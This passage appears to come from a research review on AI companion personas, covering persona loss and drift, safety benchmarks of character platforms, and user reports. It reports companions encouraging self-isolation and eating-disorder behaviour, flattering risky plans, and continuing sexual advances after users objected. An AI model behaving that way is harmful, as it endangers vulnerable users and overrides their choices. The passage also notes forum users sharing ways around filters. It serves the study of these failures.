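The software around the model can also cause a companion to lose its persona abruptly. Agentic companions, those with lasting memory, timers or tools that can act when the user is away, are particularly at risk. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated one such failure in "Paul", a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A timer regularly prompted Paul to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of these checks, Paul answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else.

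The failure never recurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the original conversation. This counted against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion that the repetitive checks had displaced the persona.

The cause was a software fault that sent the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, which happened with every later message. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second. The conversation history stayed complete, including the model's earlier replies as Paul, but the system prompt no longer contained any instruction to be Paul.

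Fraile Navarro compared 40 sessions with the fault to 20 in which the software sent the persona every time. Each session had 1 to 15 automatic checks before a human message arrived. The agent failed in 37 of the 40 faulty sessions, by treating Paul as someone else, not recognising that the user was writing to it, or replying with a code meant for the automatic checks. It failed in none of the other 20. More checks didn't make failure more likely.

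The conversation history alone could sometimes maintain the persona. When a conversation full of references to Paul's identity replaced the automatic checks, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt. It is unclear whether the checks did harm because they were automatic or because they contained so little about Paul. Putting the persona back in the system prompt fixed the problem in all ten sessions of one test.

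The loss can also be hard to notice. After a failure, the user told the agent that it was the one they were talking to, and in 13 of 37 sessions it then behaved normally. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, and the rest answered primarily as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout answered primarily as Paul. He revised the scoring after the people and models coding the replies disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

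The test checked only the agent's name, so it doesn't show whether the agent had also lost Paul's manner or values. It covered one model and one software setup, and the setup's developers have since made it send the persona on every turn by default. Still, users who complain that a character has suddenly changed may be describing a fault like this. They couldn't detect it by reading the persona they wrote, because the text would be unchanged.

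### Whether reminders help

Sending the persona every time prevented the failure in Paul, but it won't prevent gradual drift, since the models in *Persistent Personas?* drifted even with the persona in every round. Repeating the persona in the conversation is a stronger remedy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B.

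The persona was a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who told a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend. Each conversation lasted 28 turns. After every four turns, four AI judges rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54. Some conversations included reminders on a fixed schedule. In others, software added a reminder only when the total had moved too far from its first value.

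| Reminder | Symptom score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction tailored to the drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

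The last column covers the period after turn 8, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than a brief prompt to remember it. Giving reminders only when drift occurred had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it used at least as many reminders because drift was so frequent.

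For the tailored instruction, a separate model compared the student's latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. The 87% is impressive but probably inflated, because that model saw the same 18 items that the judges used to measure success and could tailor its corrections to them. A designer who wanted a companion to stay "a bit sarcastic" would first need a similarly detailed measure of sarcasm.

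The score may fall partly because a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to bring it up again, even if the character hasn't drifted. This could inflate the total decline, though it doesn't easily explain why reminders slowed it.

Each reminder had only a brief effect. On the fixed schedule, the average score barely changed between two ratings if the model got a reminder between them (changes of −0.55 to +0.82 points), and it fell by about 5 points if it didn't. The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then deleted it, which may be why the effect wore off quickly.

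Ding and colleagues got a more lasting result in their coding sessions. They inserted one short exchange that restated how the assistant should behave and gave an example. Nearly all the models they tested returned to their usual manner, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the period they measured. Placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption itself caused part of the effect. Restoring a default manner is also probably easier than maintaining an unusual character. A user like Dana does have one small advantage over the software in the ADHD study, because a reminder she types into the chat stays in the history, at least until the conversation becomes too long for the model to read in full.

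## Safety tests of characters on companion platforms

Researchers who write their own personas know exactly what they told the model. Outsiders can see little of a commercial platform's own layer, but they can question the finished characters and judge the replies. These tests cover only safety, a small part of what a designer might want to predict, but they are done on products that people actually use.

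### Sixteen platforms and 160,000 questions

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested 16 popular platforms where users publish characters for others to talk to. The platforms ranged from Character.AI, with more than 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million. The researchers left out Replika, where each user has one private companion.

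On each platform they chose 100 popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing. They took 5,000 of the harder questions from SALAD-Bench, a public set of safety tests for language models, covering 16 categories of harm such as fraud, false beliefs and adult content. They shuffled the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character a different list, then reshuffled them for the random characters, so they asked every question twice on each platform.

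The researchers asked each question in a new chat. They asked it twice in a row, because some characters open with a fixed reply and some platforms cut answers short. They joined the two replies and gave them to MD-Judge, an AI model that rates safety from 1 (safest) to 5 (least safe), and counted a rating of 3 or more as unsafe. They did not count sexual content against characters labelled for it.

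On average, 65.1% of the platforms' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Errors by MD-Judge can't explain a gap this large. Its labels matched the researchers' on 85% of the 500 answers they labelled by hand. It marked slightly more safe answers as unsafe than unsafe answers as safe, which would inflate the count of unsafe answers by only about 4%.

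The gap doesn't show what makes the platforms less safe, though. The general models answered without playing a character, so the comparison combines the effects of the persona, the company's instructions and the model. Companies often retrain the model to stay in character and speak more freely. Giving GPT-4o the same character descriptions would have helped separate these effects.

The platforms also differed widely. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third lowest. The general models all stayed below 25%. Part of the spread may come from the characters each platform allows, since Joyland expects all its characters to produce adult content and Character.AI expects none to.

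Some of the unsafe answers were clearly unrequested behaviour. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still answered 46% of adult-content questions unsafely, which fits with users' complaints about unwanted sexual messages. Age checks are a weak safeguard. Users can easily sign up with a false age, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI.

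### Which characters gave more unsafe answers

A character that answers 65% of all such questions unsafely could easily score anywhere from 52% to 78% on a list of 50 by chance. On all 16 platforms, the characters' scores varied more than chance would produce, so the characters themselves must have differed.

Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's features, such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user, from its public description, tags and opening scene. They then subtracted the platform's overall score from each character's score, so a villain who scored 80% on a platform with an overall score of 65% would count as +15 points.

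| Characters | Average difference from their platform's score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Villains, members of criminal groups, sex workers | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt characters | About +13 |
| The user's enemy | +8.2 |
| The user's lover | +7.2 |
| Characters who dislike the user | +5.0 |
| Characters who like the user | −1.9 |
| The user's friend | −4.2 |
| Child characters | −9.7 |
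| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic characters | About −10 |

A character's race made almost no difference to its safety score, and male, female and non-binary characters scored about the same. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight.

Most of these results are easy to guess. The result for lover characters is less obvious and matters more for companions, because someone who designs a devoted partner probably doesn't think of the character as risky.

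The choice of platform seems to matter more than any of these features. If the differences simply add together, a friend on Joyland would give unsafe answers to about 76% of the questions, and a villain on LoveScape to about 54%. A creator who considered only the persona would wrongly expect the villain to be less safe.

Creators also can't use the table to predict the effect of changing one feature. People who write a villain usually make him cruel as well, and perhaps label him for adult content, so his score reflects all these features together. Wei and colleagues suggest that strong characters may score as less safe partly because their creators also describe them as violent. They also note that child characters are never labelled for adult content, and the absence of that label is itself associated with safer answers. So a creator who changes only "enemy" to "friend" in a description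 shouldn't count on a 12-point improvement.

To measure the effect of that change, researchers would have to copy a character, alter only the relationship, and ask both versions the same questions many times. Researchers have compared persona prompts this way in the laboratory and found side effects that vary between models, but nobody did so here.

An unsafe answer can also be what the creator wanted. In slides about the study, the researchers imagine a user telling Asuka, a sharp-tongued character, that they feel suicidal. A stock refusal would break character, but a cruel reply that suited her could be very dangerous. The creator might have predicted that reply and even asked for it, so it could be unsafe without differing from what the creator predicted or intended. The researchers conclude that platforms should document each character's safety and let users choose the level they want.

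### Predicting which characters are less safe

Documenting each character's safety would require a way to estimate it without asking thousands of questions. Wei and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to distinguish "unsafer" characters, whose scores were more than one standard deviation above the mean, from "safer" ones, whose scores were below the mean. It used the labelled features and each character's popularity and adult setting. The best version had an F1 score of 0.81.

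F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged characters that really are less safe, and recall is the share of less safe characters that the classifier flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 30 of 100 characters are less safe, and the classifier flags 32 characters, 25 of them correctly. Precision is 25/32 = 0.78 and recall is 25/30 = 0.83, so F1 is 0.81. Flagging all 100 characters would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. If half the characters were less safe, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. The researchers don't report the mix of characters in their test, so it is hard to say how much better the classifier did than flagging every character.

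The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers left out every character between the two groups, which was about a third of all characters if the scores followed a bell curve. A platform would have to classify those characters too, and they are the hardest to place. Predictions for single categories of harm were weaker. The best F1 score for each category ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats.

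Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms could run the classifier while creators are writing a character and warn them about the likely result. This could help people who don't realise that a character written as a jealous lover may also give worse answers about other subjects. But the warning depends on data that only a platform or a large research project has. Creators can guess that a villain will be less safe than a humble friend, but they can't tell how far either is from the average without testing many other characters. Testing their own character on 50 questions would leave a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

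A platform could probably classify characters more accurately than the researchers did, because it has the full definitions that creators write, most of which outsiders can't see. But the classifier only compares a character with its platform's average, so a character on Joyland could be labeled "safer" while answering 75% of the questions unsafely, and the label might reassure its creator.

### The same support on a good day and a bad one

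In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) used simulated users to test how companions respond to someone they have talked to for a while, which one question in a new chat can't show. The "personas" in the paper describe these simulated users, not the companions.

The nine simulated users represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users. Each user had a paid Replika account with the companion set as a boyfriend or girlfriend. After 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges, the user raised a series of risky subjects and discussed each for up to 15 turns.

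GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, meaning they encouraged or normalised something dangerous. The rate depended heavily on what the user had just said. The last two rates in this table come from adding up the paper's counts.

| The user's message | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| A plan or request to do something risky | 65.8% |
| An admission of risky behaviour or distress | 21.4% |
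| A harmful belief | 13.6% |
| A constructive remark | 5.6% |
| Neutral information | 3.6% |

The paper's text describes the first three figures as shares of all harmful replies, but its tables show they are rates for each kind of message.

GPT-5 matched the researchers' own safety labels on 86.8% of 250 replies. If those replies had the same mix of harmful and harmless replies as the whole set, labelling them all harmless would have matched about 85%. The total is therefore rough, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 66%.

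Replika's manner hardly changed when its user was in trouble. About 91% of its replies supported the user or echoed what they had said, while only 3.3% redirected the conversation and 1.4% set a limit. The researchers judged each reply in light of the message before it, so they counted warm agreement as harmless after a story about a hobby but harmful after a plan to stop eating.

A designer can therefore predict a companion's manner correctly and still be wrong about its effect. Dana asked for a supportive friend, and a few pleasant evenings would confirm that she had one, but she wouldn't learn from them that the companion would be just as supportive of the loan.

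None of Replika's replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts or in the four scenarios written specifically for anxiety. But when a depressed user preferred to withdraw from other people, 46.9% of the replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In the eating-disorder scenarios, between 43.8% and 62.5% of replies were harmful. Perhaps Replika has safeguards for explicit mentions of suicide that less obvious dangers don't trigger, but an outside test can't confirm this.

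Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with two neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and found a harmful reply rate of 35.7%. When Character.AI responded supportively to a risky plan, 60.3% of the replies were harmful, compared with 71.8% on Replika. After a harmful belief, Character.AI had the higher rate, at 34.6% compared with 13.8% on Replika. Which platform looks safer therefore depends partly on the user's message. Two characters are also far too few to represent Character.AI.

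The researchers didn't vary the companions' personas, so their results don't show whether a better-written persona would have helped. An obvious test would be to add an instruction to the persona to question risky plans.

### Longer conversations give more chances to fail

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models directly rather than through companion platforms. Each of its 1,300 situations had a simulated user, a companion designed to suit that user, and a scene that could bring out one of 13 kinds of harm. These included self-harm and hate speech, as well as disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. The companion model received only its character description and the conversation, with no information about the purpose of the test.

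Claude Sonnet 5 classified each conversation by whether it contained the harm in question, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample (κ = 0.95). The average unsafe rate was 9.8% for conversations with one reply, 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. The rate also varied greatly between models, averaging 3.8% over the four lengths for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model.

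Liao and colleagues describe this as a risk that increases with the length of the conversation. But a conversation counted as unsafe if any reply was, so longer ones had more chances to fail. Among the unsafe conversations with seven replies, 16.4% went wrong at the first reply, which is about 4.6% of all conversations of that length. If each later reply had carried the same risk, the share of unsafe conversations would have been

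1 − (1 − 0.046)^7 = 28%,

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The averages therefore don't show that companions become more dangerous with each reply, although some individual models might. They do show that testing a companion with one message misses most of the failures.

The researchers also conclude that even the safest models remain vulnerable to harms specific to relationships. Among the five safest, the average rate was 9.5% for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, and 6.4% for the other nine kinds of harm. Nearly all of this gap comes from infidelity, which includes a companion saying it loves someone else. The other three relationship harms average about 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, had an infidelity rate of 27%. Infidelity could hurt someone who designed a faithful partner, but it is closer to a companion not behaving as its designer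 intended than to a danger.

### A filter trained on the failures

Liao and colleagues used the unsafe conversations to train CompanionGuard, a model that reads a conversation and labels the latest reply as safe or as one of the 13 kinds of harm. A company could add such a filter to its platform layer. On 857 test examples, CompanionGuard scored an F1 of 0.77 for separating safe replies from unsafe ones. The model it was built on, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored 0.26 when given the same list of harms. Without special training, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher than CompanionGuard, at 0.79 and 0.78, but were worse at naming the kind of harm.

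CompanionGuard caught about 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. Unsafe replies made up over 60% of the test examples, but they would be much rarer in everyday chat. If 20 of a companion's 1,000 replies were unsafe, a filter with these rates would catch about 15 of them and flag about 265 safe ones. A platform that blocked everything the filter flagged would make its companions harder to predict, since a character could fall silent or change the subject for no reason its creator could see.

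The filter did worse on real conversations, with F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.59 on two collections of companion chats. Liao and colleagues emphasise that this beats the untrained version (0.27 and 0.30), but flagging every conversation would have scored 0.46 and 0.88. Since flagging everything would be useless in practice, an F1 score means little without knowing what share of the conversations are harmful. The drop also suggests that harm in real chats looks different from harm in conversations between two models.

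### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

These rates don't measure how often a typical user gets an unsafe reply. Wei and colleagues chose difficult questions about harmful subjects, and most people never ask their companion anything like them. Juneja and Lomidze's total of 15.2% depends on how many risky messages they had the simulated users send. The rate after one kind of message, such as 65.8% after a risky plan, is more informative because it doesn't depend on how often users send such messages.

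The unsafe rate also depends on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues ran the same 130 situations with four models as the user, and the overall unsafe rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini for the main experiment because it produced the most failures. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the results a poor estimate of what happens with a real person who isn't trying to provoke the character.

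Real users might also fare worse than the simulated ones in some respects, because they may talk to a companion for months and can be distressed in ways that a model doesn't imitate well. The simulated users scored in the clinical range on psychological questionnaires, but such scores are as weak a guide to how simulated users converse as to how personas do.

The platform study covered only 200 published characters per platform and no private companions. Its results may not hold for companions people build for themselves, which may differ from characters written to attract strangers.

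The researchers also didn't ask any creators what they expected, so the tests don't measure how often creators predicted their characters' behavior wrongly. Someone who published a villain may have foreseen most of his unsafe answers, while the creator of a kind friend on Joyland probably didn't expect that character to fail most of the same questions.

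## What people who build companions report

In interviews, forum posts and app reviews, creators and users describe both what they asked for and what they got, which the platform tests left out. Their accounts are a good source of examples of companions failing to do what people intended or doing things nobody requested. But they rarely document a prediction error, because hardly anyone writes down what they expect before the first message.

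### Rude characters that stayed polite

*Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) followed 22 people from mainland China while they built companions for themselves. They used ChatLab, a website the researchers created, for seven to ten days, kept a diary, and gave an interview at the end. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, and all were at least moderately lonely and facing some emotional difficulty. Fourteen had little or no experience with language models.

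ChatLab offered more control than most commercial platforms. Participants described themselves and the chatbot in text boxes, and the website combined their answers into a prompt that they could read and edit. They could also choose among several OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 Turbo, and set the temperature. They created 118 personas, including a digital dog, a wizard and the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

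Some of these personas worked much as intended. One participant found that the chatbot spoke like a father or a husband, whichever it was asked to be. Unkind characters were harder to create.

One participant who had argued with a roommate built a chatbot version of the roommate and instructed it to be "particularly argumentative and disrespectful". Another, who wanted to confront an academic advisor, asked for a chatbot advisor who was cunning and irritable and didn't understand students. A third modelled a chatbot on a crush who was blunt in real life, and asked for "fewer polite expressions, more emotional expressions, less lecturing" and some offensive language.

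In cases like these, participants found the replies "too neutral and calm". The person who wanted the irritable advisor said that the chatbot wasn't very good at "playing bad", such as losing its temper or using inappropriate language. The evidence that these intentions were unmet is the participants' own judgement. Zheng and colleagues consulted the conversation logs when interpreting the interviews, but didn't measure how rude the replies were.

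Another participant had grown up in a family that favoured sons, and she wanted to know how it felt to be the favourite. She played a spoiled son and told the chatbot to play a mother who makes her daughters sacrifice everything for him. Instead, the chatbot mother stayed kind and treated the daughters fairly. The participant said that this hadn't met her need, but seeing another kind of family relationship gave her "a different kind of comfort".

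This politeness most likely comes from the models' training, which gives them the same helpful default that characters drift towards in long conversations. Hidden platform instructions are a less likely cause, since ChatLab displayed the prompt it sent to the model. But ChatLab also had an optional button that asked GPT-4 to rewrite the user's description more clearly, and GPT-4 may have softened some of the harsher requests. Researchers could test this by running the roommate prompt with and without the rewriting.

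Chatbots didn't always err towards kindness, though. One participant who had asked for a compassionate elder complained to it about something upsetting and got jokes instead of comfort. Some participants specified very little. One wrote a long paragraph about her own stress and loneliness but described the chatbot only as "a friend", which left almost everything else about it to the model.

The study gives no failure rate for personas. Zheng and colleagues wanted to understand why people design companions as they do, and encouraged participants to experiment, which probably produced more extreme characters than people would otherwise create. The results also come from a few OpenAI models that are now old. A companion might still manage to be mildly blunt, which is all Dana wanted, and models on other platforms might be less reluctant to insult someone.

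### Repairing a character during the chat

ChatLab users could go back and edit the persona. People on Character.AI often talk to characters that somebody else wrote, so they correct them during the conversation. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 posts written between October 2022 and March 2025 on the platform's main Reddit forum. They reworded the quotes to protect people's privacy, as in the other studies here that quote posts or reviews.

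The simplest repair is to correct the character. One user grew close enough to a character to call him by his first name, but the character's creator had entered only a last name, so the character asked who that was and the user had to explain that it was him. Other users restate the plot. One found that a character forgot the story whenever the user switched to another character's point of view, so the user wrote a summary every four messages, which included a reminder that the character wasn't supposed to be nice yet.

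Users also change the conversation history. They ask for a new version of a reply, delete messages, or edit out an unwanted word "until it gets the hint". One user tells the character to stop doing something, then deletes that instruction so the story still reads smoothly. Others write the character's actions themselves, as one user sometimes did when a companion kept watching and thinking instead of eating his steak.

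These repairs can work because the model's next reply builds on the edited text. One user said that after an edit, the next reply should come closer to what they wanted. But the effect may not carry over to a new chat.

Sometimes the repair fails and the user accepts an approximation. One person had specified a figure with an hourglass shape and a tummy, but the character kept mentioning "curves", and the user decided to "take it anyway". Another user, who was 5'5", had specified that a character was 5'3" and shorter than them, but he still "towers over" them. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stock phrase from romantic fiction overrode the instruction, which is plausible, though a single post can't confirm it. Users may also give up, as one did when a character claimed to have the powers of someone else in the same series.

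Ma and colleagues call this work invisible labour, because a conversation looks effortless when it succeeds. Edited chats are also poor evidence about the design, because readers see the character follow his description well but don't see the discarded replies. Users who reread their own chats could likewise overestimate how reliably the character will behave next time.

About 23% of the posts concerned a character's grasp of the context, and 7% concerned the work of keeping its identity in line with what the user wanted. Both groups include advice and successes as well as complaints, so the researchers' counts measure what people discuss rather than how often characters fail. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and it applied them more often than the researchers did. In a test on 400 posts, it placed 79 in the broader category about identity, while the researchers placed 56 there.

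### When the creator and the user are different people

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities and, separately, the written descriptions of 2,468 characters. Creators on Character.AI found the platform's tools opaque and often experimented to see how their text affected the replies. Some put a lot of effort into a character that still derailed the story, and some took a character offline to rework it.

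A few creators warned users in the character's greeting that they didn't fully control what it might say. This warning is one of the few public predictions in any of these accounts.

Users disagreed about who was responsible for a bad reply. Some blamed inexperienced creators, and others asked the person complaining what they had done to make the character behave that way. Some suspected that other people's conversations had made the characters behave worse. Some also blamed the platform.

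The character descriptions help explain why responsibility is hard to assign. Among the 1,468 most popular characters, 63% had a description that set up an intimate relationship with the user. In 18%, the character had what the researchers considered an unhealthy attachment, with words such as "jealous" or "obsessive", and 22% involved violence or abuse. If a user complains that one of these characters has become possessive, the user may never have asked for that behaviour, but the creator did.

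Kieserman and colleagues couldn't sort individual complaints in this way, because the posts and the descriptions came from separate collections. Users often can't either, because a character's full definition may be visible only to its creator.

Some users complained of too much sexual content. One complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal, and others were disturbed by flirtation in stories about parents and children. But the researchers found that complaints of too little sexual content were far more common. Filters cut replies off halfway through, and one user reported that even cuddling and kissing had become impossible.

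This difference in frequency may reflect who uses the forums. People who want more explicit stories have a good reason to go there, because other members share ways around the filters, but someone who dislikes a character's advances can just close the chat. Kieserman and colleagues also said they were studying the variety of users' experiences, not counting how often each occurred.

### The brother who flirted

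Unwanted advances are much more prominent in reviews of Replika. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, examined 154,315 English reviews from Google's app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed reviews that were very short or fairly long, then used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. The researchers read the flagged reviews and confirmed 800.

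| What the review described | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected | 177 |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 |
| Sexual or romantic messages that led to a subscription offer | 93 |
| A failed safeguard, such as a relationship setting or a downvote | 85 |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 |
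| Too little detail to classify | 317 |

Some reviews belong to more than one group. The 85 reviews about failed safeguards are the most relevant because they concern controls that users expected to work. Some users had repeatedly downvoted a reply or told the chatbot to stop, and others had chosen a relationship that should have ruled out romance. One user who wanted a friend received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend.

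Another reviewer wrote, "I initially selected the brother option so it wouldn't hit on me." The companion hit on the user anyway. This review comes unusually close to documenting a prediction error because it includes the user's choice, the expected result and the actual one. However, the user described the expectation only afterwards, and may be misremembering a hope as a prediction.

Choosing romance didn't prevent complaints either. Someone who had paid for the romantic partner setting wrote that the companion "assaults using asterisk roleplay" (asterisks mark physical actions in a chat). The setting specified a kind of relationship, but not how fast it should develop or what the user would welcome. Dana's instruction "never judge me" similarly didn't spell out everything she meant.

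The software around the language model probably caused part of the problem. Several reviewers received a blurred sexual picture followed by an offer to subscribe, one of them by the seventh message. A language model could have produced the flirting by itself, but it couldn't have arranged the blurred picture and the payment screen, so the company's sales method overrode the relationship these users had chosen.

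### Why complaints don't give a rate

The 800 complaints make up about 0.8% of the roughly 102,600 reviews of suitable length. The share of Replika's users who received unwanted advances could be higher or lower, because affected users may be more or less likely than others to write a review, and those who write one may not mention the problem.

If only one in 20 affected reviewers mentioned the problem, perhaps out of embarrassment, the true share would be about 16%. If anger instead made affected users five times as likely to write a review, and every affected reviewer mentioned the problem, the true share would be under 0.2%. The reviews fit all three possibilities. The researchers checked the reviews GPT-3.5 flagged but only a small test sample of the rest, so it may also have missed some complaints.

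The reviews are still good evidence that the settings could fail. A single reviewer might have misunderstood the sibling option or invented the story, but that is unlikely to explain dozens of similar accounts. The reviews also show differences that a rate would hide, such as whether a companion flirts once or continues after its user says no.

Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, searched about 158,000 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit community for 321 terms related to faults or intimacy. They found 14,081 matching records. "Scripted" appeared 1,378 times, more often than "bug" (789) or "forgot" (417). The researchers interpret this as users' disappointment that the companion didn't feel real.

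About half of the 14,081 records (7,032) contain words of intimacy, such as "I love", and only 976 of those also contain a term for a fault. By these figures, about 8,000 records mention a fault, although the paper in places describes all 14,081 as failures. The most common faults were functional problems, such as trouble logging in (3,126 records), followed by unnatural or inappropriate language (2,868), poor understanding of context (1,800) and lost progress (866).

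Even the figure of 8,000 is uncertain, because the software matched strings of letters regardless of meaning. "Unscripted" contains "scripted", so a post that praised a reply as unscripted could have added to the total. Vidler and Middleweek recommend checking their list of terms against hand-labelled posts.

The posts also date from March 2017 to 1 January 2021, when Replika still relied partly on lines people had written in advance, so a user who called a reply scripted may have been literally correct. A companion that runs on a current language model can sound just as stiff, but it generates its replies, so the same complaint would need a different explanation.

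Users rarely complain about failures they enjoy. Dana wouldn't write an angry review of a companion that praised her for lending out her savings. A collection of complaints will therefore include many forgotten names, refusals and unwelcome advances but very little flattery, even if companions often flatter users.

### Guessing at the hidden instructions

Users who can't see what a company has added to their design often form theories about it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, some Character.AI users believed that rating replies would improve a character. Others thought the characters had learned to be dominant from other people's "craziest fantasies". This is plausible, since Chai has described retraining its model on users' conversations, but users can't check whether it explains a particular reply.

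People can also be right about an effect and wrong about its cause. One Character.AI user warned that people who write only single sentences will get single sentences back. This is probably true within a conversation, but the user saw it as training the character. Someone who believes this might expect the character to keep writing at length in the next chat, and be disappointed when it doesn't.

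Companies could spare people some of the guesswork in designing companions by giving them more information. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected real system prompts from companies and user communities and sorted them by topic. They then surveyed 109 people, who evaluated example prompts and said how they wanted an AI system to behave, what companies should disclose about system prompts, and how much control users should have.

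A survey like this can show what people would like to see, but not whether seeing it would help them predict how a companion behaves. The second experiment on trait charts gives some reason to doubt that it would. Participants read the whole prompt and their ratings were still far from the model's scores, though those scores may not match the model's behaviour well.

ChatLab's participants already had access to the prompt, and many of their wishes concerned memory. The chatbot didn't consistently remember earlier conversations, and participants disagreed about what it should remember. Some wanted it to forget conversations in which they had vented negative feelings, while others wanted it to keep a complete record, including the bad times. One proposed a way to block certain memories and reactivate them later.

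Several also wanted help with the design. One suggested an assistant that would ask about the desired companion one question at a time, like the setup screens on a new phone. Such questions could reveal gaps in the design before the first chat. For example, an assistant might have asked Dana whether "never judge me" also covered her plans for her savings.

### When the company changes a finished companion

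A user who understands a companion well can still lose the ability to predict it, because the company can change everything except the text the user wrote. *Technically Love* (2026) studied Reddit posts about romance between people and AI, and classified 847 of them, about a quarter, as being about how companies run their platforms. Of these, 169 were complaints about filters or policies, 133 were complaints about updates, and 84 were about deleted chatbots or conversations.

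Replika provides the best-documented case. According to a log compiled by users, its avatars gained the ability to send selfies around September 2022, and at first only female avatars could send erotic ones. Male avatars followed in December. Complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour then reached their peak, at nearly 3% of the month's reviews. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months earlier, so it almost certainly means December 2022.)

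Italy's data protection authority barred Replika's developer from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play. Namvarpour and colleagues report that complaints about sexual harassment fell significantly afterwards. For people who had chosen a friend or a brother as their companion, the update probably removed behaviour they had never asked for.

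The same update removed something that other users had deliberately built into their companions. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that people on Replika's Reddit forum described grief like that of losing a human partner, and the moderators pinned suicide hotline numbers. The company later restored the feature for existing users. Although neither group had changed its settings, the update stopped behaviour that some users had not requested and left others with companions that no longer behaved as they intended.

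These complaints are more informative than most because of their timing. If one user says that a companion has changed, the cause could be an old memory, a long conversation or the user's own mood, but when many people report the same change in the same week, the company is much more likely to have caused it. Some of them may notice the change only because others are discussing it, so the number of posts doesn't measure how many companions were affected.

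In the second case, the model itself changed. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where some people had built companions on it. The protests were large enough that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users for a time. Pang and colleagues write that millions called for the model's return, though that number is hard to verify.

A switch like this can change the model while leaving a user's instructions and saved memories intact. The persona tests suggest that the companion may then behave differently. Dana could keep her design unchanged and find that her companion now objects to the loan, or praises her even more warmly.

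Vidler and Middleweek report that an earlier Replika update, in December 2020, wiped out the history that companions had accumulated with their users. The number of posts tripled over the following weeks, and the researchers compare users' reactions to bereavement. The average sentiment score stayed slightly positive, at 0.102 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the comparison is based on their reading of the posts rather than on the score. They chose not to quote individual users, which makes the comparison hard for others to judge.

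On Character.AI, other users can also remove a companion. One person in the study by Ma and colleagues was "sobbing" because the creator of a favourite character had deleted their account and the stories were lost. In October 2025, the company announced that it intended to ban everyone under 18, which would cut teenagers off from their characters however well they could predict them.

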